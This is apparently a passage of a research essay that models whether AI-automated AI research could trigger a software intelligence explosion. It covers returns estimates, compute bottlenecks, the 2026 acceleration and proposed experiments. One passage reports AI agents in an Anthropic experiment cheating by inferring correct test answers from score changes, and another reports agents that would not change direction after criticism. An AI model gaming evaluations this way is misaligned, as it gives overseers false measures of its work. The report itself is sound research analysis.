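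## What AI research itself shows

A change in φ would matter more in AI research than in any other field. If AI systems do the research that improves AI software, each improvement adds to the supply of researchers, and progress speeds up if the returns parameter, r = λ/(1 − φ), is above one. For the American economy, r is about 0.32, and raising φ by 0.2 would increase it only to 0.34. For AI software, most estimates of r are near or somewhat above one, so a small change in φ could determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

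In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate how quickly progress might accelerate once AI does all the research. They use a λ of 1.40 and a φ of −0.01, and assume that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. Each doubling then raises the growth rate by 31 percent, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. The table repeats their calculation with other values of φ.

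| φ | r | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| −0.41 | 0.99 | never |
| −0.21 | 1.16 | 33 months |
| −0.01 | 1.39 | 17 months |
| 0.19 | 1.73 | 12 months |

If the central estimate is right, the tenfold speedup would happen even without an increase in φ, and AI systems that raised φ by 0.2 would bring it forward by five months. The speedup would depend on better use of past knowledge only if r would otherwise be slightly below one.

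### Estimates of r for AI software

The research organisation Forethought collected the early estimates. Its 2025 paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson, defines r as the number of times software quality doubles each time total past research effort doubles.

Most of the figures in the table come from the research institute Epoch AI, and Forethought relies mainly on the figure for image recognition. The last row gives the range of central estimates that Chan and colleagues take from Ho and Whitfill. The values of φ assume λ = 1.

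| Field | r | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | 0.29 (−0.25 to 0.58) |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.38 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | −0.25 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 0.71 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| Three subfields of AI research | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.17 to 0.47 |

The estimates are less independent than they look. Forethought's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, acknowledges that it and the earlier report both draw heavily on 2024 work by Besiroglu and others. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill themselves consider the data weak and the models misspecified.

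The rapid growth of computing power over the same years is a large problem. Chan and colleagues warn that it could bias r upwards. Suppose software improves 28 percent a year while the number of researchers grows 20 percent. Counting only the researchers gives an r of 1.4. But if the computing power available for experiments grows 60 percent a year and matters as much as the researchers do, total research effort grows about 40 percent a year and r is only 0.7.

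The λ of 1.40 may result from the same problem. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the flow of discoveries by 2.6, when duplicated work should keep that multiple below two. The estimate probably attributes to researchers what their extra computing power achieved. As with the economy-wide figures, the ratio r is easier to estimate than λ and φ separately. If r were still 1.39 but λ were 0.6, φ would be 0.57 instead of −0.01.

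Other omissions bias r downwards. Most estimates measure how much computation it takes to train a model to a given standard. They leave out gains from later training and from the software tools around the model, which have contributed a lot to recent progress. So it is more likely than not, in my reading of these numbers, that

 r lies close enough to one for a change in φ to matter, but the data can't show which side of one it is on.

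### Whether the estimates apply to AI researchers

All of these estimates describe research by people. Ho and Whitfill, for example, measure research effort by counting the authors who have published in a field. Easy ideas should also run out for AI researchers, since they can't make an improvement that someone has already made, but the other parts of r may change.

AI researchers might duplicate each other's work more than people do, which would lower λ. They might also improve in ways that a head count misses. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that in the usual model, better software only lets the same chips run more copies, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of labour. Chan and colleagues add that mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, however many of them there are. If so, software that makes AI researchers smarter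 adds more to research effort than the model assumes.

Tasks that AI can't do would have the opposite effect. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research capacity eventually grows only as fast as effective computing power grows or the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks, whichever is slower. With an r of 1.39, progress still accelerates if one percent better software adds at least 0.72 percent to research capacity, and slows down if it adds less.

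Computing power could be a stricter limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examine what happens if researchers need computing power for experiments and more thinking can't replace it. In that case, with a fixed stock of chips, adding AI researchers eventually adds almost nothing to research effort. Once effort levels off, dA/dt is proportional to A^φ, and growth speeds up only if φ is above one. By the estimates above, φ would have to rise by at least 0.3, perhaps by as much as one.

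This limit may not hold. Better software can let each experiment use less compute, and researchers can sometimes predict how a large model will behave from much smaller ones. Chan and colleagues conclude that the available data rule out a software-only explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether they must.

### How much AI researchers could gain from reading

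An automated researcher that can read without tiring would probably gain less from the published literature on AI than from that of mathematics or medicine. The AI literature is young, and new methods quickly replace old ones, so a capable newcomer can reach the frontier within a few years. Mathematicians can still use a forgotten theorem from 1976 to repair a proof, but a forgotten trick for training a 1990s neural network is less likely to improve a modern language model.

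The burden of knowledge seems to be growing in AI, though the evidence is weak. The online post *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* covers 5,186 papers from 12 long-running journals and conferences, plus 1,422 well-cited preprints, published up to 2023. The average numbers of references and co-authors per paper both rose. The post suggests that an AI system able to read every relevant paper would escape this burden. A commenter replied that researchers may collaborate more because universities expect them to publish more, and the author accepted that cultural explanations were possible.

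Much of the recent progress also came from better data rather than from the kind of idea that a reader finds in a paper. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models with many combinations of each year's best public methods and best public data. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computation needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 12, while better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. A researcher can learn from papers how others filtered their data, but someone still has to collect and process it.

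The evidence on unpublished knowledge suggests the opposite. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying it could help other developers move faster. A company wouldn't bother to hide this information if competitors could find it in the literature.

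An AI system inside the company could read all of the company's research, including the log of every failed experiment, which no employee has time to do. Wider reading could help AI research most here, and it might even raise φ. If a laboratory runs more experiments every year, its staff can read a smaller share of the logs each year, while an AI system that keeps up can use a constant share.

But the logs go out of date too. An experiment on a small model from 2023 may be little help in understanding a far larger one from 2026. If only the last year or two of results are useful, the gain from reading everything stops growing once the system has caught up, which makes it a level effect.

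### How automated researchers use earlier results

An experiment at Anthropic gives some evidence of what automated researchers do with past findings. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI agents the open problem of training a strong model using supervision only from a weaker one. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers.

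Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 within five days. They used 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

That is an impressive result on this problem, but the comparison isn't equal. The agents worked several times as many hours and could submit as many answers as they liked for scoring. They also found ways to cheat, such as working out the correct test answers from changes in their score. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' ideas on new datasets. The best one worked for both mathematics and coding, and the other only for mathematics. When they tried another leading idea on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

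The agents shared their findings as they worked, and during development Wen and colleagues compared three ways of sharing them. Agents could search a database by keyword, send an AI search tool to look through it, or keep a full copy of all findings in their own workspace. Full copies worked best. Agents could browse them, and so came across useful results they wouldn't have known to search for.

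This supports the view that access to earlier results matters and that search tools don't capture all of the benefit, but it doesn't show that the exponent φ would rise. All three groups drew on a small, recent stock of findings, and Wen and colleagues describe these comparisons as preliminary. The comparisons would show an effect on φ only if the advantage of full copies grew as findings accumulated.

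The experiment also gives a reason to expect a low λ. Sharing everything didn't by itself make the nine agents explore widely. When they all started with the same open-ended instructions, they soon converged on a few approaches. A simple instruction from people, giving each agent a different starting direction, prevented this, and the team improved faster and reached a higher score.

In another study, reported in August 2026, agents settled on a direction within ten hours and did not change it after criticism. An agent that behaves this way gains little from results that arrive later, however many it can read.

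### What could explain the acceleration of 2026

AI research has recently sped up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

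A sevenfold rise in the flow of new knowledge could come from more research effort. It would take four times as much effort if λ is 1.4, and 26 times as much if λ is 0.6. AI could plausibly have supplied a good part of that extra effort. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. Davidson and colleagues show that growth in effort can keep progress accelerating even if φ doesn't change.

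A level effect could produce the same jump. If AI researchers made seven times as many discoveries from the same knowledge, perhaps because they had read all the old experiment logs, the loss would fall faster from the day they started.

A higher φ would normally take longer to show up. Suppose φ rose by 0.2 in February 2026 and nothing else changed. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, it quadruples in nine months, and the flow of discoveries is then 4^0.2, or 1.32, times what it would have been without the rise. A sevenfold difference would require a stock of knowledge about 17,000 times as large as in February 2026. A rise in φ could explain the sudden change only if usable knowledge also jumped at the start, and that jump would then explain most of the change in the data so far.

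The acceleration may also have little to do with automated researchers. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Suppose researchers had made training three times as efficient each year, but none of the gains reached a finished model until the end of the second year. Measured efficiency would stay flat and then jump ninefold, even though the pace of research never changed. This explanation fits the timing well without any change in φ.

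Pretraining loss is an incomplete measure of knowledge. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, according to Lorica (2026), *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, confirms that this later training doesn't affect the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, so measuring by loss makes the slow period look slower than it was, and the factor of seven overstates the acceleration of AI research as a whole.

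METR's investigation of Anthropic used a broader measure of capabilities. According to a summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

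More effort could explain that doubling without a higher φ. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra reasons that software would have to improve two to three times as fast, because computing power also contributes to capabilities. If experiments and labour matter equally, labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

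The close match gives some support to the view that φ hasn't changed, but it rests on rough assumptions and the staff's own impressions. Those impressions also can't distinguish added research effort from better access to past knowledge. An employee may feel 12 times as productive because an assistant writes code quickly, or because it keeps track of which experiments failed last year.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different account in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI assistance kept speeding up research, each company's progress should have accelerated repeatedly, but each accelerated only once. Anthropic may have adopted the same training method later, which would make the speedups a level effect from a single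 discovery. That discovery can't directly explain the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, though, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining.

### Experiments that could measure φ

Researchers could separate these causes by giving different amounts of past research to equal teams of agents, each with the same model, computing power and time, then repeating the test after the literature has grown. The invented outputs in the table show what they might find if output follows the earlier equation with a reading limit, where a = 0.3 (the value of usable knowledge) and d = 0.2 (depletion).

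| What the team can read | Output when 10,000 results exist | Output when 100,000 results exist |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 | 12.6 |
| A random tenth | 5 | 6.3 |
| A random 1,000 results | 5 | 3.2 |

At both dates, the teams that read everything produce twice as much as those that read a tenth. That gap is a level effect, and φ is 0.1 for both groups. The teams limited to 1,000 results initially produce as much as those that read a tenth, but they fall behind as the literature grows because their φ is −0.2. Testing only at the first date would not reveal this difference.

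Changing the number of agents in some teams would let researchers measure λ and so work out how much of any speedup came from effort. The experiment could follow the design of Patel and Han's study, which paired each year's methods with each year's data to separate their effects. The task could come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which contributors cut the time needed to train a small language model from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under a minute and a half in March 2026. The code for every record is public, so agents could start from the records of different dates.

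The main difficulty is that models learn published findings during training, so an agent may still be able to use a paper's findings when it can't open the paper. Researchers could avoid this by training models only on text from before a chosen date, which would be expensive, or by using unpublished results, such as a company's own experiment logs from after the model's training ended.

The tests would also need many teams. In the example, the gap between full readers and those limited to 1,000 results grows by only 23 percent when the literature doubles, and chance differences between teams could easily hide that. The restricted teams' papers would also need to be chosen at random. If those teams got the best tenth of the literature, they might do nearly as well as the full readers, and the experiment would measure how well someone had chosen the papers.

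None of the studies described here ran such a test. Wen and colleagues came closest, but they varied how agents searched their findings, not how many they could see, and didn't repeat the comparison with a larger stock of findings. Ho and Whitfill also conclude that targeted experiments are the best way to learn more about the returns to AI research. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, which would at least let outsiders remove the effect of extra effort from the historical record.
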